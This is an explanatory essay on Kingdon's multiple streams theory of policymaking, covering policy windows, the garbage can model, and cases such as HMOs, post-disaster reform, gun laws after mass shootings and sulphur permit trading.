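# Policy windows and ready-made proposals: Kingdon's multiple streams theory and its lessons for AI safety policy

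## What Kingdon studied and what he concluded

The multiple streams framework is a theory of why governments take up some issues and proposals and not others. The American political scientist John W. Kingdon set it out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book about the US federal government. Kingdon held that problems, proposals and political conditions develop mostly separately, and that policy is most likely to change when someone joins all three during a short favourable period, which he called a policy window. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report more than 30,000 citations of the book on Google Scholar and 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply the framework, covering sixty-six countries.

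Kingdon wanted to explain why officials focus on certain problems and certain remedies. Senior officials have time for only a few of the matters that fall to them, and Cairney (2018) points out in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that evidence of a problem's size does not settle which ones they choose. They can ignore a subject for years and then, within months, discuss it widely in hearings and presidential speeches. They are also selective about remedies, seriously considering only a handful of the things a government could do about a problem such as hospital costs.

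### The interviews

Kingdon asked people who worked in health and transport policy what was occupying their time. According to SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study guide to the book, he conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the federal government. He also used 23 case studies, government documents, party platforms, press coverage and opinion polls. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, calls these panel interviews, meaning that Kingdon went back to respondents over several years. He could therefore follow subjects as they gained and lost attention, whereas a historian working backwards from a finished law would see only the subjects that led to legislation.

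The interviews gave Kingdon a rough picture of who matters. The administration (the president, presidential staff and political appointees) was considered important in 94 percent of them, with Congress close behind. The mass media were considered important in only 26 percent, since they mostly reported what government was already doing. Interest groups came up often, but more as blockers than as promoters of anything new. These are insiders' impressions, and insiders may underrate pressures that reach them indirectly. Still, the interviews indicated that prominent people such as the president and leading members of Congress put subjects on the agenda, while academics, career officials and congressional staff worked out the options. People who draft proposals therefore mostly have little control over when anyone will want them.

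Kingdon also used his evidence to reject some familiar explanations. Tracing a policy to its origin did not help, because there was always an earlier originator. Rational planning, in which people set goals before considering options, did not match what his respondents described. They seldom defined their goals precisely and often championed a solution before they had identified a problem. Incrementalism, the view that policy changes in small steps, fit the gradual development of proposals but could not explain the large, sudden shifts he saw in officials' attention.

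### The garbage can

He found a better starting point in research on universities. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organised anarchies", organisations whose members have vague and inconsistent goals, do not really understand how their own procedures produce results, and drift in and out of decisions as their time allows. Four things flow through such an organisation more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants, and choice opportunities, which are occasions when the organisation has to decide something, such as a hiring or a contract. Each choice opportunity is like a garbage can. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they happen to be carrying, and the outcome depends a good deal on what is in the can at the time.

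On this view, a solution is somebody's product, and it may well exist before anyone has noticed a problem for it to solve. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a computer, which they describe as an answer "actively looking for a question" and not just a remedy that a payroll office discovers when it needs one.

They also built a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. Each problem requires a set amount of effort, and a choice is made once the effort spent on it covers the requirements of all the problems attached to it. In each period, people and problems move to whichever of the choices open to them looks closest to completion. Some choices resolve their problems. Others resolve none, because they are made quickly while the problems are attached elsewhere, or made only after their problems have moved to another choice. Across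 324 variations, the simulated organisation left an average of only one of its ten choices unmade, but 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. Only 40 percent of choices resolved any problem.

So an organisation can make many decisions while solving few problems. But the simulation gives no evidence on whether solutions often come before problems, the idea Kingdon would use most. Cohen and colleagues replaced particular solutions that could be matched to particular problems with a single number, held at 0.6, that scales down the effort participants put in. The idea rests on the studies of universities behind the model.

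Kingdon kept that claim, and with it the independence of the streams. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he wrote that people generate and debate solutions out of self-interest, for instance to keep a job or expand a unit, and not because a problem or a coming decision calls for them. But he applied the model to the whole federal government and cut the four streams to three: problems, policies and politics. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes this as folding participants and choice opportunities into the politics stream. That is roughly right, although participants appear in all three of Kingdon's streams, and his policy window serves much of the purpose that choice opportunities served in the original model.

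In a chapter he added for the second edition, Kingdon answered critics who took his model to mean that policy is close to random. He pointed to regularities within each stream, and to how budgets, public mood and procedural rules limit which problems, proposals and political conditions people can link.

### The working parts

The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials and the public believe need government action. Officials learn of conditions from routine figures such as costs or disease rates, from crises, and from feedback on existing programmes. A condition becomes a problem only when people believe that something should be done about it, and many bad conditions are never seen that way.

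The policy stream contains the proposals. Kingdon described a community of specialists (researchers, congressional staff, budget analysts, interest-group experts) who try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, then amend them and try again. He compared this community to the "primeval soup" in which molecules floated before life began. Most change comes from recombining old elements, and which ideas survive depends on criteria such as technical feasibility. Getting specialists, officials and the public used to an idea, which Kingdon called "softening up", can take years.

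The politics stream includes public mood, organised interests, elections and changes in who holds office. Politicians reach agreement by bargaining, whereas specialists in the policy stream try to persuade one another.

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has a real chance of being acted on. A pressing problem or a political event, such as a new administration taking office, can open one. Coupling means joining a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity. The person who does this is typically a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, money or reputation in getting a proposal adopted. The stream metaphor can mislead here, because merged streams are hard to separate, while a coupling can easily fail. Cairney prefers to compare it to a space launch, which the controllers call off unless every relevant factor is right.

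Kingdon concluded from these parts that if nobody has started on a proposal by the time the window opens, it will usually come too late, because attention moves on quickly and a workable proposal takes years to develop. This conclusion has made his book popular with advocates.

### Attention, options and law

Kingdon's claims were mostly about the steps before adoption, the point at which a proposal becomes law or binding policy. He separated the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying serious attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects moving towards an authoritative decision. He separated both from the alternatives, the policy responses that officials seriously consider.

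Bill Clinton's health care initiative of 1993, one of the cases Kingdon added to the second edition, shows why the distinctions matter. The problem was widely recognised and the politics looked favourable, so health care reform gained a prominent place on the governmental agenda. But specialists had not settled on a proposal, and the subject had trouble moving on to the decision agenda. Kingdon did not go so far as to claim that a ready proposal gets laws passed. As Signé notes, his original framework did not explain why many issues that reach the agenda never lead to a new policy, and later scholars have added a further stage to cover this.

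### Health maintenance organisations, 1970 to 1973

Kingdon's case of the health maintenance organisation, or HMO, is especially useful for seeing how the parts of his theory work together. An HMO collects a fixed payment in advance for each member and provides the medical care itself, so it earns nothing extra from more tests or longer hospital stays. In 1970, American providers usually charged a fee for each service.

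The basic idea had been in the policy stream for decades. *The Origins of Managed Health Care* traces it back to a clinic in Tacoma, Washington, which in 1910 began offering lumber mill owners and their employees a broad range of care for fifty cents a month each. During the Second World War, the industrialist Henry Kaiser had a prepaid plan set up for his shipyard workers in California.

Paul Ellwood, the Minnesota physician who would take the idea to Washington, came to health reform through a hospital's financial troubles. Ellwood (2011), in *Paul M. Ellwood, Jr., M.D. In First Person*, recalled running a polio hospital that ran out of patients after the 1955 vaccine. He and his colleagues turned it into a rehabilitation hospital, but as they got better at rehabilitation, patients went home sooner, the beds emptied and the hospital began to lose money. Ellwood thought of filling the beds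 with children who had learning disorders. Then, on his evening rounds, he came upon a ward of crying five- to ten-year-olds and decided that the economic incentives were leading him to harm them.

Over the following years, Ellwood assembled a view of health reform from scattered sources. He had read about the Kaiser plan in a 1943 *Reader's Digest* article. He took an interest in Peter Drucker's work on management at General Motors, and later in an article by Robert Levine on using incentives to make large enterprises serve public ends. This is much like the recombination Kingdon described. Remapping Debate's *Managed cost, mismanaged care* reports that Ellwood had already been developing his ideas for years when the Nixon administration asked him to consult in 1970.

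By then the administration had a cost problem. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for the old and the poor, had started in 1966 and soon cost far more than estimated. *Health Policy and the HMO*, a 1972 article, likened the overruns to those of the defence industry and described a local financing crisis provoked by Medicaid.

In the politics stream, Richard Nixon's victory in 1968 had put new people in charge of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. They included Lewis Butler, an assistant secretary, and John Veneman, the undersecretary, both part of a group from California (Sledge, 2023, *Policy Escalation*). Nixon also faced competition from Democrats, who in 1970 proposed the Kennedy-Griffiths bill for a national single-payer system, in which the government would insure everyone. Remapping Debate mentions the belief that Nixon took up HMOs partly to neutralise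 the bill.

The coupling dates to May 1970. In an interview, Managed Care's *New Optimism From the ‘Father of the HMO’*, Ellwood said that the term "health maintenance organization" came out of a meeting that month with Butler and Veneman at the Du Pont Plaza Hotel. It described an organisation that would combine insurance with care and compete on price and quality. An old arrangement now had a new name and a market rationale that a Republican administration could accept. This is Ellwood's own account of his importance, but others widely credit him with the phrase.

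By Remapping Debate's account, Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman raised the proposal with him only the day before the announcement. Nixon replied that he was "not too keen on any of these damn medical programs." Ehrlichman answered that this one relied on private enterprise and that its incentives favoured less medical care, and Nixon warmed to it. He announced the plan on 18 February 1971. Later that year, according to *HMOs Competition and Government* (1975), a departmental White Paper set a national goal of 1,700 HMOs by 1980.

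Congress passed the HMO Act in 1973. Medical costs had by then been on the governmental agenda for several years, and HMOs had become a serious alternative in the roughly nine months between the hotel meeting and the announcement. Adoption was slower and much more uneven. Nixon's 1971 strategy also included a new insurance plan for poor families to replace most of Medicaid, and requirements that employers provide insurance and that insurers sell good policies to people who were already ill. Sledge recounts that the plan as a whole gained little support from Republicans and failed to win over the Democrats who controlled the key committees. Because the same administration had proposed all of these measures together, an account of how proposals reach the agenda cannot by itself explain why the HMO provisions fared better.

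Sledge also offers a different explanation of why health insurance came up at all. Nixon's officials had begun with welfare, where they wanted to replace the existing cash benefit with a guaranteed minimum income for families. They then had to work out how the new payment would interact with Medicaid, which led them on to redesigning the whole insurance system. Butler and Veneman, the two men at the hotel, were among the strongest advocates of the welfare plan. If Sledge is right, part of the demand for a health proposal arose from work on another proposal, which counts somewhat against the idea that the streams are largely independent. But Sledge's account explains less about why HMOs in particular were available, and Kingdon's still seems better on that point.

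Kip Sullivan, a critic of managed care, argues in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kip Sullivan on the Creeping Privatization of Medicare* that Congress and Nixon misdiagnosed the cost problem by blaming an excess of medical services rather than the price of each one. Ellwood's proposal worked mainly by reducing the quantity of services, so it suited a government worried about costs only if that government believed Americans were getting too much care. The argument for HMOs provided both that belief and the remedy.

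## How policy windows open and why they close

Rising medical costs and a new administration both helped put HMOs on the agenda in 1970. Kingdon treated these as two different kinds of opening. A problem window opens when a problem gets officials' attention, and a political window opens when the political situation changes, most obviously after an election. It helps anyone preparing a proposal to know which kind to expect, because they can plan around the date of an election but not the date of an accident.

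### Problem windows

*From policy theory to application*, by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, collects examples from earlier case studies of the indicators, events and feedback that alert officials to a problem. A rise in a housing affordability index drew attention to the housing market. Floods and a crisis over the European Union's budget rules drew attention to other issues. Less dramatic events also drew attention to problems. Leading politicians with obesity-related health problems were readier to see childhood obesity as a public problem, and Knut, a polar bear cub at the Berlin Zoo, became a symbol of global warming. Feedback can come from formal evaluations or from civil servants who report that a programme is not working.

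None of these is enough to open a window. Herweg and colleagues add that policymakers must also think the issue relevant, which is much more likely when it threatens their re-election. Germany's first coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, under Gerhard Schröder, had promised to bring unemployment down to a specific number but took up the subject only half a year before the next election. Zohlnhöfer argues that Schröder believed he could lose office if he did nothing. He bases this on remarks from Peter Hartz, who headed the commission that worked out the reforms.

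The second condition makes the theory easier to test, because politicians who feared for their seats should have left signs of it in interviews, speeches or memoirs, and a researcher can look for those separately from the outcome. Without the condition, a researcher could take any reform, find an earlier accident or bad statistic, and declare that a window had opened. The condition works less well for appointed officials or a president in a final term, who have no election to lose.

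### Political windows

A political window opens when the makeup of the government or parliament changes, or when the national mood shifts. Replacing one minister can be enough. In this account, interest groups do not open windows, since they mostly try to block or amend proposals already on the agenda.

New office-holders are more receptive to proposals that fit their party's programme, but party is only a rough guide to what they will accept. Herweg and colleagues give the example of a cut in unemployment benefits. Most people would expect this from conservatives, but a social democratic government might accept it if convinced that it would reduce unemployment.

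Public mood is harder to identify. Kingdon used the term to mean that many people across the country are thinking along similar lines, and he warned that this may not match opinion polls. Politicians respond to the mood they believe they see. Herweg and colleagues accept polls as a substitute because parties now commission them and act on them, but they also report that key figures in the German labour reforms misjudged the mood. If politicians can misread it, a political window can open without much change in public opinion, or stay shut after a real change that nobody in office has noticed.

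### Predictable and unpredictable windows

Some policy windows open on a known date. Kingdon's example was a law that comes up for renewal, which gives Congress an occasion to change, expand or abolish the programme. Budgets and elections also recur. Other windows, such as those opened by an airliner crash, are unpredictable. Kingdon also counted the "fluky election" that unexpectedly replaces key decision-makers as unpredictable. The date of such an election is usually known, so advocates can have a proposal ready by then, but they may not know who will be in office to consider it.

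*Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) identifies four types of window in Kingdon's work. Routine political windows result from scheduled procedures, discretionary political windows from the choices of individual politicians, and random problem windows from accidents and crises. Spillover problem windows occur when people bring a related subject into a window that is already open.

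Kingdon thought scheduled windows dominated in US federal politics. Howlett hypothesised from this that the more institutionalised a type of window is, the more often it will occur, and looked for evidence in Canada. He counted how often six subjects were mentioned in the federal parliament between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, capital punishment and drug use. He then used spectral analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into regular cycles and shows how strong each one is. If the mentions depended on random events, no cycle would stand out. All six subjects had fairly strong cycles. Acid rain came up on annual and half-yearly cycles, constitutional issues on a half-yearly cycle, and capital punishment on five-month and 30-month cycles.

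This is decent evidence that parliamentary attention is not random, but weaker evidence about policy windows. Parliaments meet on a calendar, which would make mentions of almost any subject somewhat regular. Members can also bring up acid rain twice a year without coming close to acting on it. And a series with regular cycles can still contain occasional shocks.

If scheduled windows are as common as Kingdon believed, advice to be ready for the next disaster leaves out many opportunities. A law with an expiry date gives people years of notice, so they can start drafting proposals with the deadline in mind. The warning that it is too late to begin once a window has opened applies most to crises.

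Success in one field can also open a window in another. According to SuperSummary's summary of Kingdon, politicians try to repeat a successful approach in adjacent areas. By then they know that the argument works and roughly who will support it, and opponents can no longer object that nobody has tried it.

A crisis can have a similar effect on a neighbouring subject. The Covid-19 pandemic forced health bureaucracies to coordinate more closely, and policy entrepreneurs used this to change treatment services for patients with drug addiction, according to research cited in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues. Nixon's officials had similarly come to health insurance through welfare reform.

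### Why windows close

Commons Library, an online library for campaigners, summarises the reasons Kingdon gave for the closing of windows:

- The problem seems to have gone away, or people think they have fixed it.
- People conclude that the effort is going nowhere.
- The crisis passes.
- A key official leaves.
- No single proposal emerges.

A policy window can close once the problem seems fixed, even if it isn't. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, describe how this can happen after a disaster. Governments under pressure to "do something" may rush out a measure to show determination, or they may reassure the public that the existing system is sound. Either response could satisfy people long enough for them to stop asking for more. Advocates of thorough reform can therefore lose their chance when a government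 adopts a weak measure, as well as when it refuses to act.

A change of personnel, such as a new minister, can open a window for one group's proposal and close it for another's. A window can also close because no proposal is ready. Clinton's 1993 health initiative ran into trouble partly because specialists had not settled on one. Advocates can do more in advance about this cause of closure than about any other.

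Kingdon thought that a proposal begun after a window opened would usually come too late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) likewise argue that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so people may need to produce solutions before policymakers notice the problem. The HMO case suggests what is possible within a window. Ellwood and Nixon's officials turned prepaid care into an administration policy between their hotel meeting in 1970 and the announcement in February 1971, but prepaid care itself had taken decades to develop.

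Cairney and Zahariadis also write that most windows for major change close before anyone can exploit them. This is plausible but hard to check, because most researchers who apply Kingdon's framework study cases in which the agenda did change. Herweg and colleagues want them to look also for windows that led to nothing. One way is to start with a list of events, chosen without knowing what came of them, and see whether policy changed afterwards.

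### What follows a disaster

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. In 1997, Thomas Birkland, one of Petridou's co-authors, defined a "potential focusing event" more strictly. It is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to prepare their account of it. This definition excludes Knut the polar bear and slow trends such as rising medical costs.

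Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will have a substantial effect on the agenda, and there is no obvious reason AI incidents should be easier to predict. Events that do reach the agenda typically reveal a policy failure. People can argue that the event would not have happened, or would have been less severe, "if only" somebody had acted. Specialists may have known about the failure for years before the most important decision-makers heard of it.

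But people can complete the "if only" in more than one way. After an outbreak of food poisoning, they can blame the supplier, the restaurant or the food safety regulator, and each choice points towards a different remedy. Petridou and colleagues observe that even calling an event a crisis is a political act, because some participants want the subject on the agenda and others want to keep it off.

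Nohrstedt and colleagues tested in 85 countries whether natural hazards lead to better disaster policy. They took the hazards from EM-DAT, an international database of floods, storms, earthquakes, epidemics and similar events. The database includes events that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international aid. They measured policy using governments' scores under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each government rated its own progress on 22 activities, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

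The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared this change with the number of hazard events in 2007–2011 and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses. They measured all of these against each country's own long-term average, because a storm that is routine in one country can be exceptional in another.

About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve more. If anything, they improved slightly less. The researchers estimated the relationship using different measures of harm and four baseline periods. The slopes averaged −0.08, so a country with twice its usual harm would typically score less than a tenth of a point lower than one with its usual harm. Only six of the estimates were statistically significant. Separating countries by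 income, or hazards by type, made little difference.

Countries varied widely around the average. Chile and Japan are both high-income countries, and their losses were about 5.5 and 3.4 times their respective 30-year averages. Japan's losses included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Chile's policy score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain in the study, while Japan's did not change.

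The scores are a crude measure because governments graded themselves, and a country could tighten its nuclear safety rules without changing its score for general disaster planning. Starting scores made no significant difference to the results, which suggests that the results weren't due to well-prepared countries having little room to improve.

Nohrstedt and colleagues compared several years of hazards with several years of policy and found that more disaster does not, on average, bring more of this kind of reform. They did not examine what followed each flood or earthquake, so we cannot conclude that most disasters change nothing. The finding is still bad news for anyone who plans to wait for a big enough catastrophe. Most countries reported progress anyway, while working through a shared list of activities and reporting on it at regular intervals.

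Kingdon's theory survives this result fairly well. He never held that a disaster was enough on its own, and the study did not measure whether a proposal was available or whether politicians felt threatened. Nohrstedt and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on factors such as how polarised the subject is, how the various sides present the event, and which of them have access to decision-makers.

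### Gun laws after mass shootings

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examines what followed 169 mass shootings in the United States between 1989 and 2014. It counts incidents in which an attacker killed at least four people, including at least three who were not the attacker's relatives or romantic partners, and excludes killings related to gangs, drugs or other crime. The study also covers the 20,409 gun bills that legislators introduced in the fifty states between 1990 and 2014, and the 3,199 gun laws that passed.

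The timing and location of shootings are close to random, so the researchers could treat them almost as an experiment. They compared changes in gun legislation in states that had just had a shooting with changes in all other states. Their model also accounted for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and whether the legislature was in regular session.

A mass shooting led to about 15 percent more gun bills in the state where it happened over the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3 percent. These are large effects for events that account for 0.13 percent of American gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting produces as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Legislators appear to respond much more to attention than to the size of the problem. An hour of gun-related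 coverage on the national evening news was associated with 13 percent more bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, and the study could not fully separate the effects of coverage and deaths.

Introducing a bill costs a legislator little, and passing one is another matter. The number of gun laws rose by only 9 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. To find out which way the laws went, Luca and colleagues hired eight people to read summaries of them without knowing the state, the year or the party in power. Two people read each summary, and the analysis used only laws that both of them classed as tightening, or both as loosening, gun control. These made up 37 percent of the total. Changes in the year after a shooting depended heavily on who controlled the legislature:

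| | Republican control | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | up 48% | up 11%, not significant |
| Gun laws enacted | up 32% | up 7%, not significant |
| Laws loosening restrictions | up 115% | down, not significant |
| Laws tightening restrictions | no significant change | no significant change |

The clearest effect of the shootings on enacted law was that Republican legislatures more than doubled the number of laws loosening gun restrictions. Opponents of gun control argued that somebody on the scene should have been armed, although its advocates might have expected such vivid evidence of what guns can do to help their side. In the year after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns in schools. In the year after the Santa Fe High School shooting, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry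 weapons. Both examples come from after the period in the data, but they illustrate this argument.

The study's estimates for laws that tighten gun restrictions are imprecise, so it does not rule out a moderate effect. For shootings with ten or more deaths, the researchers found a significant increase in such laws under both parties, though from only 11 cases. Their method also removes any change that all states share in a given year, so it could not detect a shooting's effect on the country as a whole, and the most notorious shootings may have had a larger effect than the study measured.

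It is also unclear why gun-rights supporters did better. A plausible reason is that they were better organised. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that opponents of gun control were more likely to write letters or donate money, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. But Republican politicians may have preferred looser laws all along and used the attention to pass them. Luca and colleagues did not measure which side had bills already drafted, so their study cannot settle whether preparation made the difference.

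Poliquin evidently thinks preparation matters. In UCLA Anderson Review, he expected advocates of stricter gun laws to be well informed and ready to promote specific policies whenever the issue made news, which earlier versions of the movement had not been able to do. He also thought the issue remained divisive. By then, more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions opposing enforcement of new gun restrictions.

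Voters near the shootings reacted differently from Republican legislatures. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. He got similar results when he compared successful shootings with failed ones. This local swing did not stop the party from using the window. A county is usually a small part of a state, so most Republican legislators may have had little to fear from it.

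People can also use a window to promote a remedy that has little to do with the event that opened it. Petridou and colleagues cite an account of how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after the September 11 attacks to argue that Saddam Hussein had firm links to al-Qaeda and possessed weapons of mass destruction. This led to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### How long a window lasts

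Kingdon wrote that windows "do not stay open long", but neither Howlett's study nor the gun study measures their length directly. Howlett's study comes closest by measuring cycles in attention. Mentions of nuclear power and Native affairs rose and fell in cycles of four and six months, and mentions of drugs in cycles of six and eight. These are intervals between peaks of attention, which could be much longer or shorter than the period in which a proposal has a real chance.

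Luca and colleagues found their effects in the calendar year after a shooting, but we can't tell from annual counts whether the opportunity lasted two months or ten. The timing depends partly on which institution has to act. A president can send disaster relief or order a military strike within hours or days of an event, while it is still in the news. A state legislature usually cannot act until its next session. Advocates who want an executive decision may need a finished draft within days. Those who want a state law may have more time to draft it, but they have to keep legislators interested until the session begins. If they fail, they "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", as Kingdon puts it in a passage quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

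## How a proposal is made ready before it is needed

People waiting for a window can use the time to work on their proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis think Kingdon's metaphor of separate streams partly captures a difference in speed. A US president can raise a problem quickly, while the officials and specialists who produce solutions work slowly.

Having a solution may also affect which problems get attention. Cairney writes that policymakers will not dwell on a problem that nobody can solve. If he is right, a good proposal gives them a reason to take up a subject they would otherwise put aside. This is hard to check, because a researcher would have to separate the problems officials ignored for lack of a solution from those they ignored for other reasons.

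### From many ideas to a short list

Specialists in the policy stream criticise and amend one another's proposals. In a passage reproduced by the University of Utah, Kingdon wrote that this often takes years and "may be endless". Many ideas become prominent for a while and then fade.

Kingdon compared the process to natural selection, but specialists revise a proposal because they expect a particular objection, while mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs. For example, when a budget analyst says that a scheme will cost too much, its author knows to reduce the cost.

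The result is a short list of proposals that specialists regard as serious. Several can compete to solve the same problem, and specialists need not agree on which is best. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* notes that getting onto the list usually takes time and many different tactics. When officials turn to the subject, they mostly choose from this list.

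Specialists sometimes also revise a proposal to make it politically acceptable. Signé describes research by Valin and Huitema on the European Union's water policy, where experts went back and forth between technical advice and what politicians could accept, a process Valin and Huitema call "transcoding". This blurs Kingdon's contrast between specialists who persuade and politicians who bargain, because the specialists were already allowing for the bargaining as they designed the policy.

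### What a proposal has to survive

Kingdon gave several criteria that determine which ideas last. A proposal has to be technically feasible and fit the values of the specialists who judge it. Specialists also consider what it would cost and whether the public and elected politicians are likely to accept it. They often apply these tests long before any politician sees the proposal, so an idea can fail without a vote.

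Technical feasibility means someone has worked out how the policy would operate. British "prevention" policy did badly on this. It aimed to move public services from reacting to people's problems towards intervening earlier in their lives. Cairney reports that it had high support but little discussion of how to deliver it, and it often proved too vague to put into practice. Almost nobody opposes prevention, which may be why the idea got so far without the details.

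Pollution permits that companies can buy and sell conflicted with some specialists' values. Economists had worked out the basics of how they would work by the late 1960s, but many environmentalists objected that the permits gave companies a licence to pollute. Better estimates of how much money the permits would save could not resolve that objection, because it was about whether anyone should be able to buy a right to pollute.

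Cost held back national health insurance under Jimmy Carter. He had supported a comprehensive plan in his 1976 campaign, but in 1978 he proposed to phase it in only as the economy and the budget allowed. Senator Edward Kennedy, the leading advocate of national health insurance in Congress, broke with him over those conditions.

A policy can be overturned when specialists misjudge what the public will accept. Federal safety rules led manufacturers to fit cars of the 1974 model year with a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The device was cheap and more or less worked, but drivers hated it, and Congress barred regulators from requiring it in 1974.

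Elected politicians long blocked a charge on barges for using federal waterways, one of the transport subjects Kingdon followed. Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had asked for one. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the case for the charge was that barges competed with railways for bulk cargo, and the government paid for the waterways while the railways had to pay their own capital costs. But members of Congress from districts with barge traffic had strong reason to protect the subsidy, and few others had much to gain by fighting them over it.

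Advocates have the most influence over feasibility, since more work will often fix a bad design. They can sometimes change specialists' values, though slowly. Whether the cost is tolerable depends a good deal on the budget when the window opens, so a proposal that was too expensive one year may look affordable three years later with the same text.

These criteria easily lead to circular arguments, because anyone can look back at a successful proposal and find that it was feasible and acceptable. A fair test has to score proposals before anyone knows whether they will succeed. Signé credits Cairney and Zahariadis with moving in this direction by turning demonstrated feasibility, agreement with prevailing norms and acceptable cost into measurable indicators.

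In China, however, an infeasible proposal can have an advantage, according to a study by Zhu that Cairney cites. If the proposal is politically acceptable but the bureaucracy cannot deal with it routinely, it attracts attention from the public and senior leaders, which can lead to major change.

### Softening up

A proposal can meet all of these criteria and still fail because few people have heard of it. Softening up is meant to prevent this by making the idea familiar before the window opens.

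Airline deregulation, another of Kingdon's cases, went through the usual steps. From the early 1960s, economists argued in published work that federal control of fares and routes kept prices high, and the argument became familiar to specialists. In 1975, Kennedy held Senate hearings that drew attention to the much lower fares on flights within California and within Texas, which federal regulators did not control. This gave politicians and reporters a comparison they could easily repeat. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978.

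Hearings can serve this purpose even when they are about something else. In 1976, the Senate held hearings on replacing a large lock and dam. The Eno Center retells an account by the journalist T. R. Reid, in which Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, got bored and began asking every witness what they thought of charging barges to use the waterways. No barge could reach New Mexico, so its shippers gained nothing from the subsidised waterways. Congress imposed a tax on barge fuel in 1978, in the same law that authorised the new lock and dam.

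Legislators also introduce bills that they know will not pass. John Dingell, a congressman from Michigan, proposed national health insurance at the start of one Congress after another from the 1950s onwards, as his father had done. Such a bill gives supporters a specific proposal to endorse, and lets its sponsor learn who objects, and to what, at little political risk.

The audience for softening up can be small. A paper published by Ifri, a French research institute, compares two American environmental laws. Congress quickly passed a 1986 law on asbestos in schools because removing asbestos was popular. The renewal of the Clean Air Act was stuck in Congress for nearly a decade. When it advanced in 1989 and 1990, it included tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. There was no popular movement for the permits, but they had broad support from both parties, which the paper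 attributes to years of research and advocacy by environmental economists among policy elites.

Softening up took more than three decades for the barge charge and about fifteen years for airline deregulation. Prepaid medical care had existed for sixty years before Nixon's officials adopted it, although for much of that time nobody was trying to make it federal policy. Cairney says it is unclear how long the process usually takes. He contrasts Kingdon's evolutionary picture, which suggests slow progress towards acceptance, with work by Smith that likens ideas to chameleons, able to change quickly to suit new surroundings. All three proposals became federal policy, so they don't show how many others failed despite decades of advocacy.

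One way to save time is to import a policy that another country or state has already tried, since specialists there have done much of the criticism and supporters can cite the policy's record. But a policy accepted abroad will not necessarily be accepted at home. Most countries agreed to the same package of measures in the World Health Organization's convention on tobacco control, and Cairney reports that they have carried it out very unevenly, in some cases hardly at all.

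Advocates can also take a proposal to an institution that is more sympathetic to it. The Scottish Parliament had no power over health and safety at work, but it controlled public health. Campaigners could therefore pursue a ban on smoking in public places through the Parliament by presenting it as a public health measure. Cairney at first thought this might be one of many such moves, but he saw no others in the next ten years.

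### How ready is ready?

Advocates often describe a proposal as "ready" without saying how developed it is. It may be only an idea, such as charging companies for pollution. A design also settles who has to do what, which agency is responsible and roughly what the policy will cost. Legal text puts the design into words that a legislature could enact or an agency could issue as a rule. The most advanced proposals also have a sponsor who will introduce the text, and their advocates know who will support it.

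The sulphur permits went through all of these stages. In a 1968 book, the Canadian economist John Dales proposed a market in rights to pollute water. From the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency experimented with limited forms of trading, for instance by allowing a new factory in a polluted area if its owner arranged larger cuts elsewhere. In 1988 a report called *Project 88*, sponsored by a Democratic and a Republican senator, recommended a market in permits to deal with acid rain. The administration of George H. W. Bush included this market in the Clean Air Act bill it proposed in 1989, with help from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group.

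The idea had two prominent sponsors before anyone had written the final text. Officials had also seen a version of trading work in the 1970s, which probably mattered more than any draft could have. Even with this preparation, the window for the permits did not open until there was a president who wanted a clean air law. Ronald Reagan had opposed new controls on acid rain throughout the 1980s.

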